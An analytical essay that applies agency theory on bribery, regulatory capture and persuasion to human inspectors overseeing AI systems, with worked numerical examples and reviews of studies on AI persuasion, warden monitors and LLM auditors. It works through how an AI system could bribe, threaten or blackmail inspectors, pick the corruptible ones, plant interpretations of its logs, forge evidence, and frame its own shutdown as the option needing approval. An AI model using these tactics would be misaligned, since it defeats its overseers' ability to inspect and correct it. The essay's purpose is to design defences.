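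Threats can be legal as well as physical. In 2002, banks hurt by the Argentine central bank's decisions could easily take legal action against their regulators, and the central bank had trouble filling its board. Its president, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity and resigned when Congress refused. In the model, immunity protects honest officials from false accusations but also shields corrupt ones, so it reduces corruption only where the courts are weak. An AI system that could fabricate convincing evidence against an inspector might make good courts as unreliable as weak ones.

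Once an inspector has taken a bribe, the system can threaten to expose her. Leppamaki stresses that a blackmailer can't commit to making no further demands after the victim has paid. An inspector who foresees this should value the bribe less. If she has already taken it, an amnesty for inspectors who come forward would at least give her a way out.

### Protecting people who report

If an agent can punish an inspector for reporting, the principal can help by making it harder to tell that she did. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, study an agent who threatens to retaliate against an inspector if the principal intervenes. Her reports are soft information, meaning that they can't be verified. If the principal intervenes only when she complains, each intervention reveals that she complained, so the agent can threaten to punish her specifically for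 complaining. The principal protects her by making its interventions depend less on what she reports.

In an invented example, reporting a locked fire exit is worth 20 to a factory auditor, and the owner threatens her with harm worth 50 if the clothing brand sends investigators.

| Policy | Chance of investigation if she reports | Chance if she stays silent | Expected harm added by reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
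| Investigate only after reports | 100% | 0% | 50 |
| Ignore some reports and add random investigations | 60% | 30% | 15 |
| Investigate every report and most other factories | 100% | 70% | 15 |

She stays silent under the first policy and reports under the other two. The owner must now also punish auditors who kept quiet, or let some investigations pass without retaliating.

A principal could hardly ignore 40% of reports that an AI system had copied itself, so the third policy looks more suitable for such cases. It protects the inspector just as well and ensures that every report is examined, but it requires many more investigations. Either policy fails if the system can tell from the inspector's behaviour whether she has reported, because it can then base its retaliation on that instead of on what the principal does.

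The principal might also collect reports from several people, so that no single informant is decisive. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, warn that this can fail when the punishment is very large compared with what the offender gains. An offender who has wronged one person then has a reason not to wrong another, so true accusations tend not to coincide. Yet each potential accuser is more willing to speak if she expects others to. Their reports then depend on what they expect of one another and may carry almost no information. One remedy is a smaller punishment. A rule that an AI system is permanently deleted after any confirmed breach might have the same problem.

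### Inspectors who might have no price

All these calculations assume that any inspector will give in to a large enough bribe or threat. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that some of the officials who refuse in their model may be incorruptible. If a principal could find such people, the size of the bribe would not matter.

Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, tested Indian students and government nurses for dishonesty. Participants rolled dice in private and were paid more for reporting higher scores, so an unusually high total suggested cheating. Students who cheated were more likely to want a government job. The Harvard Crimson's *Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service* (2013), reporting on an earlier version, put the difference at 6.3%. Nurses who claimed above-average scores were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent from work.

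Results on the task are therefore related to conduct at work, but they distinguish only weakly between people. The task also involved little money, so it can't show what a nurse would do to save her child. Hiring the most able applicants would not have changed the average level of dishonesty. Hanna and Wang also found that students' stated attitudes to corruption poorly predicted which jobs they wanted, so an interview about ethics may achieve little.

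*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite pattern in Denmark, where honest people were more likely to choose public service. Dishonest people cared more about money and preferred better-paid private jobs. The American Economic Association's *You can't buy honesty* (2019) suggests that Denmark's lower public pay may be part of the reason.

This complicates the case for high wages. A wage premium gives an inspector more to lose, but it may also attract people who are motivated by money. Low pay is also risky, because AI companies can offer the most able candidates far more. A principal might pay well and select inspectors more carefully, though neither study provides a test that could identify an inspector nobody could bribe.

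Espionage shows that people who are indifferent to money can still be won over. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames sold secrets to Moscow for more than $2 million. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba out of political conviction, without a salary. A generous reward for loyalty might have competed with the money Ames received, but it would not have swayed Montes. An AI system that understood its inspectors well could look for what each of them cared about most.

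### Paying for proof of an offer

The principal can also reward an inspector for proof that the inspected party tried to bribe her. She can earn this reward even if she has found no breach, and the attempted bribe suggests that there is a breach to find. In Leppamaki's model, whistle-blowing leaves the principal better off than a contract that only outbids the bribe, and under some conditions it eliminates the cost of collusion.

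If the same ceiling of 60 applies, this reward can't match a larger bribe, but it makes approaching the wrong inspector dangerous. Suppose seven inspectors in ten would report an offer and the other three would accept it. The system gains 100 from a successful bribe and loses 200 from a reported one. It would then lose 110 on average by making an offer to a randomly chosen inspector, not counting the bribe itself.

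But the system can choose whom to approach. If it correctly identifies 80% of each kind of inspector and approaches only those who seem willing, it still loses about 11 per offer. At 90%, it gains about 38. An honest majority may therefore protect the principal from a human briber but not from a system that judges character better. With k far above one, the system could also win over some of the seven who would have reported an ordinary bribe.

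The reward also works only if the inspector can prove that she received an offer. A system could tempt her without proposing a deal, by mentioning in passing that it has been thinking about her son's illness and hopes to have more time to work on it. If the principal paid for reports of such remarks, inspectors would have a reason to provoke or exaggerate them.

The principal could make inspectors suspicious of real offers by sending them false ones. If 99 offers in 100 were tests, an offer of a treatment worth $2 million would be worth only $20,000 on average to an inspector, less than the $60,000 reward for reporting it. This idea also goes beyond the published models. But pretending to offer a cure to the mother of a sick child would be cruel, and the system could prove its offer genuine by supplying part of a treatment that worked, which the principal couldn't fake.

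### Whether agency theory applies to AI

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that more capable agents make delegation disastrous. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who fears that AI systems will increasingly pursue easily measured targets and their own influence at people's expense. Agents can gain from the fact that others don't see everything they know and do, and economists call these gains "agency rents". Hanson expects them to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI systems do twice as much for people, people may lose about twice as much to agency problems and still come out ahead.

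Hanson adds that most agency models already assume agents who reason perfectly, and that the losses they predict are usually modest. His example is a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king, who must hire people to manage his affairs. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable managers. Hanson therefore thinks anyone who claims AI is radically different should have to argue for it.

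In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, Stuart Armstrong replies that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals being strong enough to stop them. The young king is safer if courts and other nobles can restrain his regent.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, examined the literature and consulted contract theorists. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that courts enforce contracts and that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The second assumption rules out unforeseen actions, so these models can't show whether an AI system will do something catastrophic that nobody foresaw. Small changes in a model's assumptions may also completely change its conclusions.

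A commenter on the post pointed out that the search is hard to check because Carlier and Davidson did not describe how they carried it out. They still see some use for agency theory, and think new models could help estimate how much AI agents might gain. Christiano told them that his scenario doesn't require unusually large agency rents, and that the greater danger comes later, when AI systems use the influence they have accumulated. Hanson objected in the comments that his claim was only about the burden of proof, and that critics could dismiss any theory by listing its assumptions.

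Hanson's point about perfect reasoning partly holds for bribery. Tirole's contractor already knows exactly what the inspector has found and never misjudges an offer, so greater intelligence alone doesn't invalidate r ≥ kG. But the principal has to put numbers into that condition. A town can estimate what a contractor would save and how he might pay, whereas a principal facing a superhuman system may not know what it wants or what it could offer. The treatment for the inspector's child is the kind of unforeseen action that Carlier and Davidson have in mind. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) objects similarly that classic models unrealistically assume the principal knows an AI system's bias.

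More recent papers still disagree about how much of agency theory applies to artificial agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that agents built on language models can have hidden goals and private information, the situation the theory was designed for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also applies the theory, but argues that incentive pay, the usual remedy for a human manager, "has no purchase" on artificial agents. That objection matters less for inspection, because the reward goes to a human inspector.

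Economists have also begun to model AI agents. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), an AI agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance evaluations without delivering the intended software. The agent foresees how many workers the firm's owner will hire in response. However, the model has no inspector for the agent to bribe, and it specifies the agent's aims in advance.

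Hanson suggested that Carlier and Davidson look for strange past situations that resemble the ones people fear. They thought military security might be a closer comparison than most agency models, since guards have killed the leaders they were supposed to protect.

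## How arguments the inspector cannot follow win approval

An AI system that cannot bribe or threaten an inspector may still persuade her. Much of the economic work on this problem concerns bank regulators, who must judge methods that the banks often understand better than they do.

### Bank regulation before 2008

Regulators require banks to hold capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The first international rules, the Basel I accord, were crude. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, notes that they treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan. In the 1990s, banks argued that the rules had fallen well behind the banks' own methods of measuring risk, which was partly true. From 1996, regulators let banks use their own statistical models to calculate the capital they needed against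 trading losses, and the Basel II accord later extended this to losses on loans. Some banks' capital fell to as little as 2% of their assets, so a 2% fall in the value of those assets would have wiped it out.

In *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, Hakenes and Schnabel (2013) suggest that some regulators agreed to what banks wanted because they didn't understand the banks' arguments and were afraid to say so. The title comes from the economist Martin Hellwig, who had a different explanation. He thought regulators were so impressed by the banks' techniques that they lost sight of the conflict between bankers' interests and the public's.

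### Searching for a favourable argument

In their numerical example, a bank is equally likely to be good or bad. A good bank has a 20% chance of getting into trouble, and a bad one has an 80% chance. The regulator can tighten the rules, which costs society 4.4, or leave them loose and risk a crisis that costs 10. If she knows nothing more about the bank, she expects a crisis half the time, so she tightens the rules. She leaves the bank alone only if she thinks it is at least 60% likely to be good. (She both inspects the bank and decides what to do, so the model has no separate principal.)

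The bank can look for an argument to change the inspector's mind, at some cost per attempt. A good bank finds a favourable argument in 80% of attempts and a bad bank in 20%. The bank can discard whatever counts against it and show her a single favourable argument.

Arguments also vary in complexity, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The bank understands arguments with a complexity of up to 0.7 and can't use harder ones. Suppose first that the regulator understands every argument. If she accepted any favourable argument, she would learn very little, because by the model's formulas nearly all good banks and 94% of bad ones would find one. She therefore accepts only arguments whose complexity is at least 0.432.

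Requiring a minimum complexity makes acceptable arguments rarer, although complex arguments are no more truthful than simple ones in this model. A good bank now needs about five attempts to find an acceptable argument and a bad bank about 19, so more bad banks give up. The regulator approves 99% of good banks and 66% of bad ones, so an approved bank is 60% likely to be good. She can't hold to a stricter standard, because an argument that meets this one already gives her reason to approve.

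The minimum rises one-for-one with the bank's sophistication. It also rises when the cost of finding arguments falls. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats the computing resources needed to produce persuasive messages, whether human or artificial, as a key part of their cost. If an AI system could search for arguments at a tenth of the bank's cost, Hakenes and Schnabel's formula would put the minimum at 0.673, just below the complexity of the most complex argument the bank can use.

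### Approving what one cannot follow

Suppose half of all regulators understand arguments only up to level 0.5. A regulator who admits this limit can ask for arguments between 0.232 and 0.5 instead of between 0.432 and 0.7. The range is equally wide, so acceptable arguments are as hard to find as before, the same banks find them, and her decisions are exactly as good as an expert's.

A regulator may harm her career by admitting that she can't follow a bank's argument. Hakenes and Schnabel assume that her later pay depends on how able she seems. An expert would either accept or refute a complex argument, so a regulator who says that she can't follow it shows that she isn't an expert. If her reputation is valuable enough, she approves the bank instead.

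The bank doesn't know which kind of regulator it faces, but it can now gamble. Suppose each attempt to find an argument costs 1 and escaping tighter rules is worth 20. The bank has found a complex argument that counts against it, but a weaker regulator wouldn't recognise it as unfavourable. Showing the regulator this argument gives the bank an even chance of approval, which is worth 10 less on average than certain approval. A good bank keeps looking because it can find a favourable argument for about 3 more, whereas a bad bank would have to spend about 13, more than the 10 it would gain, so it shows the regulator the argument it already has.

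Experts catch the banks that gamble. Since fewer bad banks now bring them genuine arguments, experts can lower the minimum complexity from 0.432 to 0.327, and a bank they approve is still 60% likely to be good. The weaker regulator has to use the same minimum to pass as an expert, but she approves nearly every bad bank. The table applies the model's formulas to banks of different sophistication, with the weaker regulator's limit fixed at 0.5.

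| Bank's sophistication | Share of bad banks she approves | Chance that a bank she approves is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 88% | 53% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 50% |

When the bank is far ahead of the inspector, her approval leaves the chance that the bank is good at 50%, the same as before anyone argued. Her approval loses most of its information while the bank is only slightly ahead. If the model is a fair guide, an AI system would not have to be superhuman to make some inspectors' approvals nearly worthless.

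A crisis does little to expose an inspector who approved a bank without understanding its argument. At a bank sophistication of 0.7, the banks she approves get into trouble 49% of the time, compared with 44% for banks that experts approve. If people initially thought she was 50% likely to be an expert, the formulas imply that they would still put the chance at 43% after a bank she approved failed. If she had admitted that she didn't understand the argument, they would have put it at zero.

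A regulator who admits her limits can do as well as an expert only if simple arguments are as informative as complex ones. That may be true for a bank whose safety can be judged from a simple capital ratio. If AI systems' behavior had no accurate explanation that inspectors could follow, an honest inspector would have to reject some safe systems.

The model fits what happened before 2008 in that banks paid their staff far more than regulators did and presumably knew more about measuring risk. But Hakenes and Schnabel have no direct evidence that any regulator bluffed, and claim only that it may well have happened.

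### Relying on the inspected party's figures

A regulator may also accept a bank's figures because producing her own is a lot of work. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) describes a regulator who can either pay for her own study of a firm or pass on a less accurate one that the firm supplies for free. The government can see that she delivered a study but can't judge its quality.

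In the trench example, suppose the town pays an inspector $5,000 for a soil report, the cost of taking her samples. Her samples are right 90% of the time, and the contractor offers her a survey that is right 70% of the time. If the ground is sand, he keeps a surplus of $20,000 when the report says "sand" and $60,000 when it says "rock". If she submits his survey and the town believes it is her own work, his average surplus on sand rises from $24,000 to $32,000, and she saves $5,000. Both gain without promising each other anything, so they need no side contract. Agrell and Gautier call this soft capture.

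The contractor offers his survey only because the inspector would otherwise take samples. If she could not take them, he would give her nothing, since any information about the ground reduces his surplus. Agrell and Gautier conclude that a regulator's expertise matters even if she never uses it, because when she could produce very good figures herself, the firm must supply better ones to satisfy the government.

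The town may decide to tolerate soft capture. To get the inspector to do her own sampling, which costs her $5,000, it would have to pay her for correct reports. Sampling raises her chance of being right by only 20 percentage points, so the payment for a correct report would have to be at least $25,000, and more if the contractor could also bribe her.

Agrell and Gautier give an example from Sweden, where the government told the electricity regulator to write service quality rules. In 2001 the regulator endorsed voluntary rules that the industry's association had drawn up. When parliament later pressed for independent rules, the regulator based its proposal on the structure and compensation amounts in the association's rules.

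The use of banks' internal models looks similar. Weber (2012), in *Structural Regulation as Antidote to Complexity Capture*, argues that modern finance is so complex that even public-spirited regulators come to depend on the industry for information. The industry then in effect becomes the regulators' agent and can mislead them as other agents can mislead their principals. In a clear example from Kwak, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment banks, let the largest of them calculate their capital with their own models. In return it received new powers to oversee them, which it hardly used. Agrell and Gautier's reasoning suggests that banks with so little to fear from an independent check would have supplied less accurate figures.

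### Asking to see everything

A regulator who suspects that a bank is showing her only its most flattering model could demand to see all its models. Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, show that the bank may respond by producing less information, even if inspecting the models takes the regulator no effort or money.

In their example, scaled up here, a bank owes its creditors $100 million and can invest $100 million in a project. The project's prospects depend on which of four equally likely conditions holds. If the project fails and the bank can't repay its creditors, they bear part of the loss, so the bank's shareholders sometimes gain from a bad investment.

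| Condition | Project's average profit ($ million) | Shareholders' average gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −80 | −17 |
| B | −20 | 22 |
| C | −20 | −8 |
| D | 60 | 60 |

The regulator wants the bank to invest only under condition D, while the bank's shareholders want it to invest under B as well. The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the condition, or a rough one that shows only whether the condition is A.

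Suppose the regulator sees every model. If the bank builds the detailed one, she allows the project only in D, and shareholders gain $15 million on average. If it builds only the rough one, she allows the project whenever the model rules out A, because the average profit across B, C and D is positive. Shareholders then gain $18.5 million, so the bank builds the rough model and invests in B, C and D.

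If she instead agrees not to look further, the bank shows her the rough model and builds the detailed one for its own use. It then avoids investing in C, where its shareholders would lose too. Shareholders and creditors together gain $10 million on average, compared with $5 million if she sees everything.

The answer changes if the bank owes only $80 million. Its shareholders then have more to lose from a bad investment, so the bank builds the detailed model even though she will see it. She should therefore look at everything, and the total gain rises to $15 million. More generally, Leitner and Yilmaz find that close monitoring works best when the bank's private gain from producing information is either high or low, for example when the bank has very little debt or a very large amount.

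Banks with capital of only 2% had very large debts, so this argument probably doesn't justify the light supervision they received before 2008. It could matter more for AI developers, because a developer that had to hand over the result of every safety test might run fewer tests.

### Trusting people who seem to know

The regulators in these models work out what each argument is worth to them. Kwak thinks many real regulators simply came to see the world as bankers did. He calls this cultural capture and describes three ways it can happen.

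People trust members of their own group more than outsiders, even when experimenters have assigned the groups at random. Bank regulators often worked on the premises of the banks they supervised. In 2010, officials setting up a new consumer protection agency visited one of these banks, and an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and explained that he worked for the bank's regulator.

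People also defer to high status, even when that status is irrelevant to the question. In one experiment, participants offered more money to people called "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the experimenters had chosen the stars effectively at random. Banks had wealth and glamour as well as support from Nobel Prize winners. Regulators who couldn't follow the mathematics of the new risk models had to choose between an old rule that everybody knew was wrong and a new theory that famous economists endorsed.

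Finally, it is harder to act against people one knows. After a meeting with US Treasury officials, the blogger Steve Waldman wrote that he left with more sympathy for them and had been "corrupted, a little", though according to Kwak the only material benefit of attending was cookies.

Kwak expects these influences to be strongest when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to study it. Like Hakenes and Schnabel's weaker regulator, an official in this position approves an argument she can't judge. But she believes the people who made it, so she isn't bluffing. Making it safe to admit confusion would therefore help less, since she may not feel confused.

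Cultural capture can't by itself explain why regulators became more lenient when they did. Kwak acknowledges that group loyalty, status and friendship mattered long before the crisis. He suggests that they mattered more in those years because finance had become more complex, the industry spent more on lobbying, and bankers' pay had risen far above regulators'. Deregulation also had other causes, including presidents who appointed officials already in favour of it.

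An AI system has no old friendships with its inspectors, but it could still gain a great deal of status with them by being right about everything they could check.

### A better story about known facts

An inspector can follow an argument and still reach the wrong conclusion. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies a persuader who offers only an interpretation of facts the audience already has. It assumes that people adopt whichever interpretation makes those facts most likely.

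In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and her next three succeeded. An investor wants to predict how her sixth will do. In fact, every company has had the same chance of success, though nobody knows what it is. The entrepreneur says she has changed and only her recent record counts. The table shows their method applied to each point at which she might say she changed.

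| Companies that supposedly count | Predicted chance that the sixth succeeds | Probability of the actual record under this story |
|---|---|---|
| All five (the truth) | 57% | 1.7% |
| Last four | 67% | 2.5% |
| Last three | 80% | 8.3% |
| Last two | 75% | 2.8% |
| Last one | 67% | 1.7% |

Every story in which something changed makes her sixth company look more promising than it is, and fits her record at least as well as the truth does. The most flattering story, in which the change comes at her first success, makes the record about five times as likely as the truth does. A factory owner whose plant failed two inspections and then passed three could make the same case for his new manager.

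The better a story explains the facts, the less surprising they are and the less they should change anyone's mind, which limits what a persuader can achieve. They can't turn one successful free throw into proof that a player is the next LeBron James, because ordinary players often make free throws. Wrong stories are most persuasive when the facts are messy, because the true explanation leaves much to chance that a false pattern can seem to explain. A longer record doesn't necessarily help, because it gives the persuader more places to claim that a pattern begins.

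Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people can't invent their own interpretations. In the basic model, people also don't allow for the persuader's bias or for her choosing the story after seeing the facts. A trained inspector may do better, though the main results still hold when people are somewhat sceptical of biased persuaders. If the persuader is an AI system whose behaviour nobody else can explain, inspectors may depend on it for interpretations, as the model assumes.

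Persuaders are also more effective when they can tell each person a different story in private. In Aina's *Tailored Stories*, the persuader offers interpretations without knowing what the listener will observe. An AI system might similarly give its inspectors interpretations in advance for whatever they later find in its logs.

Regulators heard other interpretations of the financial system before 2008. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Kwak reports that a vice chair of the Federal Reserve and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and that policy did not change. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model offers one possible reason. After years without a major crisis, the claim that modern finance had made banks safer may have seemed to fit the record better than Rajan's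 warning. But the critics' status might have won them the argument anyway.

### Telling capture from honest error

The crisis doesn't prove that banks had captured their regulators. As Kwak points out, a sensible policy can turn out badly by chance, and many of the disputed decisions were within the range of reasonable disagreement at the time. In Hakenes and Schnabel's example, banks approved by experts fail 44% of the time and banks approved by bluffers fail 49% of the time, so a principal would need more than a thousand approvals by each kind of regulator to tell them apart by outcomes.

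Most of the regulators' mistakes that Kwak describes helped the banks, whereas one might expect some honest mistakes to have hurt them. This pattern is better evidence of capture than the crisis is, but a regulator who sincerely believed in free markets would have made mistakes in the same direction.

Rejected warnings are also ambiguous. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed to exempt them from more state laws. It received over 2,700 letters, and most of the ones that weren't form letters opposed the plan. The agency knew of these objections when it kept the core of the plan, but we can't tell from the letters whether it rejected them on their merits.

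Honest error is a less plausible explanation when an agency breaks its own rules. In 2008 the Office of Thrift Supervision let the lender IndyMac backdate new capital so that it appeared better funded than it was, which helped it avoid extra restrictions. The office depended on fees from the institutions it supervised and seems to have competed to supervise them by promising lax regulation, so the case is better evidence of the influence of financial interests than of persuasion.

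Evidence of what the inspected party privately believed is more useful. Leitner and Yilmaz describe a study by Behn, Haselmann and Vig of German banks moving their loans from the traditional rules to internal models. The banks reported lower chances of default for loans they had already moved than for loans still waiting to move. Yet the moved loans defaulted more often, and the banks charged higher interest on them. A bank that had honestly underestimated the risk would have had no reason to charge extra for it. Plosser and Santos found that large American banks with less capital reported lower risks than other banks did for the same loans.

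These studies suggest that banks misled their regulators, but they don't explain why the regulators believed them. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture depends on what the industry intends and does, so a regulator can be captured without acting in bad faith. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, for instance, the listener makes an honest mistake that the persuader chose for her.

A principal could find out why an inspector approves bad cases by changing one condition at a time and checking whether the inspector approves fewer. The tests in this table extend the published theories.

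| Possible reason for her approvals | Change that should reduce them |
|---|---|
| She is afraid to admit that she doesn't understand | She can say so without her employer learning who said it |
| She saves work by using the firm's figures | Someone else pays for and carries out independent tests |
| She trusts the people who made the argument | She reads the argument without knowing whose it is |
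| She has heard only one interpretation of the facts | She also hears another that fits them equally well |

Kwak doubts that researchers could run experiments like these on regulatory policy, where many influences act on a few large decisions. The experiments should be easier to run with inspectors who each judge dozens of cases, because the principal can randomly choose which cases to handle differently.

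## Limiting what an argument can change

How much a principal should limit arguments depends partly on how persuasive AI systems are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released June 2026).

### AI systems against expert persuaders

In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a persuader. They didn't know whether the persuader was a human or an AI system. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

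The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, practising against the AI system that had beaten them and seeing the responses it would have given in their place.

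| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount they write. They replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the coached debaters tied with them. The limits also cut the checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

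Across the groups, the total number of these claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI system increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

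Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, the effect on new donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading would not help a principal whose inspector had signed an approval on the day of the conversation.

These experiments provide little evidence about trained inspectors. The participants were survey volunteers, and most were giving opinions on questions with no agreed answer. An inspector can check claims against the evidence, consult colleagues and take several days to decide, and she knows that the inspected party has an interest in her decision. Knowing more about the issue protected participants only slightly. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among the more knowledgeable participants and 7.0 points among the less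 knowledgeable. The experiments also did not test repeated conversations on one subject, and an inspector might talk to the same system for months.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the results probably don't carry over to ordinary life yet, and says that AI persuasion is unusually hard to measure. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also doubts this, arguing that AI systems can win a debate but can't make people listen. That is less reassuring about inspectors, whose job requires them to listen. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, report that AI agents under test have already pressed real people to accept harmful changes, and call for tests of persuasion in such settings.

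### Warnings from a second AI system

A second AI system could read the conversation and warn the inspector about manipulation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested such a "warden" with 120 people. Each participant consulted an AI adviser on four decisions, such as which candidate to hire or how much of a computer's contents to open to a coding assistant. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate. The warden could warn the participant privately but could not block the adviser's messages.

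Advisers with a hidden goal got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. But the warden also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, the warden too often misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths as manipulation.

Whether the warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. If one adviser in ten is dishonest, the warden prevents 3.5 bad decisions and 7.7 good ones in every 100, which is worthwhile if a bad decision does more than about twice as much harm as a good one does good. If only one adviser in a hundred is dishonest, the harm must be about 24 times the good.

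A warden can help even if it is less capable than the adviser. In simulated conversations between language models, dishonest advisers succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden. A warden no more capable than the model it was protecting cut this to 13.5%, and one as capable as the adviser cut it to 10.8%. But the gap in ability between today's models may be much smaller than the gap between a warden and a superhuman system.

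A warden also has to read the messages it judges, so they may persuade it too. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* that a plausible opinion from a clinician could lead an AI system to abandon a correct medical decision, even when the researchers had fabricated the opinion to support a wrong answer.

### Machine inspectors under pressure

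The principal could also use an AI system as the inspector. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, asked language models to play an auditor estimating how much a manufacturer should set aside for losses such as unpaid bills. In one case, the managers had recorded $850,000 and the audit team expected about $1.95 million. After the model gave its estimate, someone told it the figure was too high or too low, without giving a reason or new evidence.

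When the client's chief financial officer called the estimate too high, the stronger models (the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet) never lowered it. Claude Haiku lowered it in about a third of trials. A hint that the client might offer the auditor a job did not make the models more compliant, and most of them identified it as a threat to their independence.

The models deferred more readily to people with no stake in the answer. An unexplained objection from the partner in charge of the audit significantly changed the average estimate in nine of the twelve model configurations. An objection from a colleague or a reviewer at another firm did so in seven. Some models moved only towards the more cautious figure, but others moved in either direction.

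An inspected AI system might exploit this deference by persuading a human colleague of the machine inspector, or by posing as an outside reviewer. The system could also offer arguments, which Wang left out of the challenges. When the managers' explanation came with three supporting documents, most model configurations moved their first estimate between 20% and 70% of the way towards the managers' figure. This shift is reasonable if the documents are genuine, but a superhuman system might be able to forge convincing ones.

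Wang suggests telling the models to treat any unsupported objection as a request for evidence rather than a reason to change the estimate. The study did not test whether this works.

### Admitting confusion and refusing by default

In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, an inspector may approve an argument she can't follow because admitting she doesn't understand it would harm her career. The principal can remove that incentive by treating "I don't understand" as an ordinary finding, with no effect on her pay or promotion.

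An inspector who is allowed to say she cannot follow an argument may say so to avoid work. If checking an argument takes two days and giving up has no consequences for her, she may give up every time. The principal could occasionally send her arguments that people with her training can normally follow, and see how often she gives up on those. It should judge her on many cases together, because she would become afraid to admit confusion again if a single mistake counted against her.

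The principal must also decide what to do when she doesn't understand an argument. If she refuses by default, she rejects any request she can't confirm is safe. A complicated argument then gains the inspected party nothing unless that party can also make it clear.

Suppose an AI system makes 100 requests, 95 safe and 5 harmful, and the inspector can follow the arguments for half of each kind. If the principal refuses the rest, it turns down 47.5 safe requests and 2.5 harmful ones on average. This is worthwhile if a harmful request does more than 19 times as much damage as a safe one does good. If the system has made all five harmful requests hard to follow, the principal still refuses 50 requests, but 45 are safe and five are harmful, so the threshold falls to 9 times.

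These numbers are invented, and they may overstate the principal's loss. A system with a safe request has a reason to explain it more simply when it knows the inspector will otherwise refuse. Over time, a larger share of the requests that inspectors can't follow might then be harmful. But some safe requests may have no simple explanation, and the principal would lose those permanently.

Refusing a request must also be safe. If the system asks to install an urgent security repair, refusing could be more dangerous than approving. The system might also present the harmful option as the one that requires no approval, for example by describing its continued operation as normal and a shutdown as a change that inspectors must justify. The principal should therefore decide in advance what happens if nobody approves anything, and not let the inspected party influence this during the inspection.

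### Shorter and slower messages

Hackenburg and colleagues' results are direct evidence for limiting how much a system writes and how fast. The limit reduced the AI systems' effect on opinions by 4.2 points, or about 30%. With the limit, the systems were still as persuasive as a coached debating champion, so a cap may only lower a system's persuasiveness to that of a very good human advocate.

A cap also gives the inspector time to check the claims she hears. If checking one claim takes ten minutes, 37 claims take about six hours and 12 take two hours. The experiment doesn't show whether the slower pace or the shorter messages mattered more, because the researchers changed both at once.

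A more capable system limited to 12 claims may be much better than today's models at choosing the most convincing ones. It could also spread a long argument over many short conversations. Even in the experiment, the restricted AI systems wrote about a quarter more words per conversation than the coached debaters, because their conversations had more turns. The principal should therefore limit the total number of words as well as the length of each message.

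A length limit can rule out true explanations, because some are long. A factory manager can explain a padlocked door in 55 words, but an AI system may need several pages to explain a fault that developed over months. One compromise is to limit the commentary but not the evidence, for example by letting the system hand over all its logs but giving it only a page to explain them. The inspectors should then choose which logs to examine, because a system that guided them through millions of entries could control what they noticed.

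### Keeping the decision away from the conversation

The principal can also have one team talk to the inspected party and another make the decision. The first team records its measurements on a standard form and attaches the evidence. The second team reads the form and the evidence but never hears the arguments, so the inspected party can't change the decision just by persuading the people it talks to.

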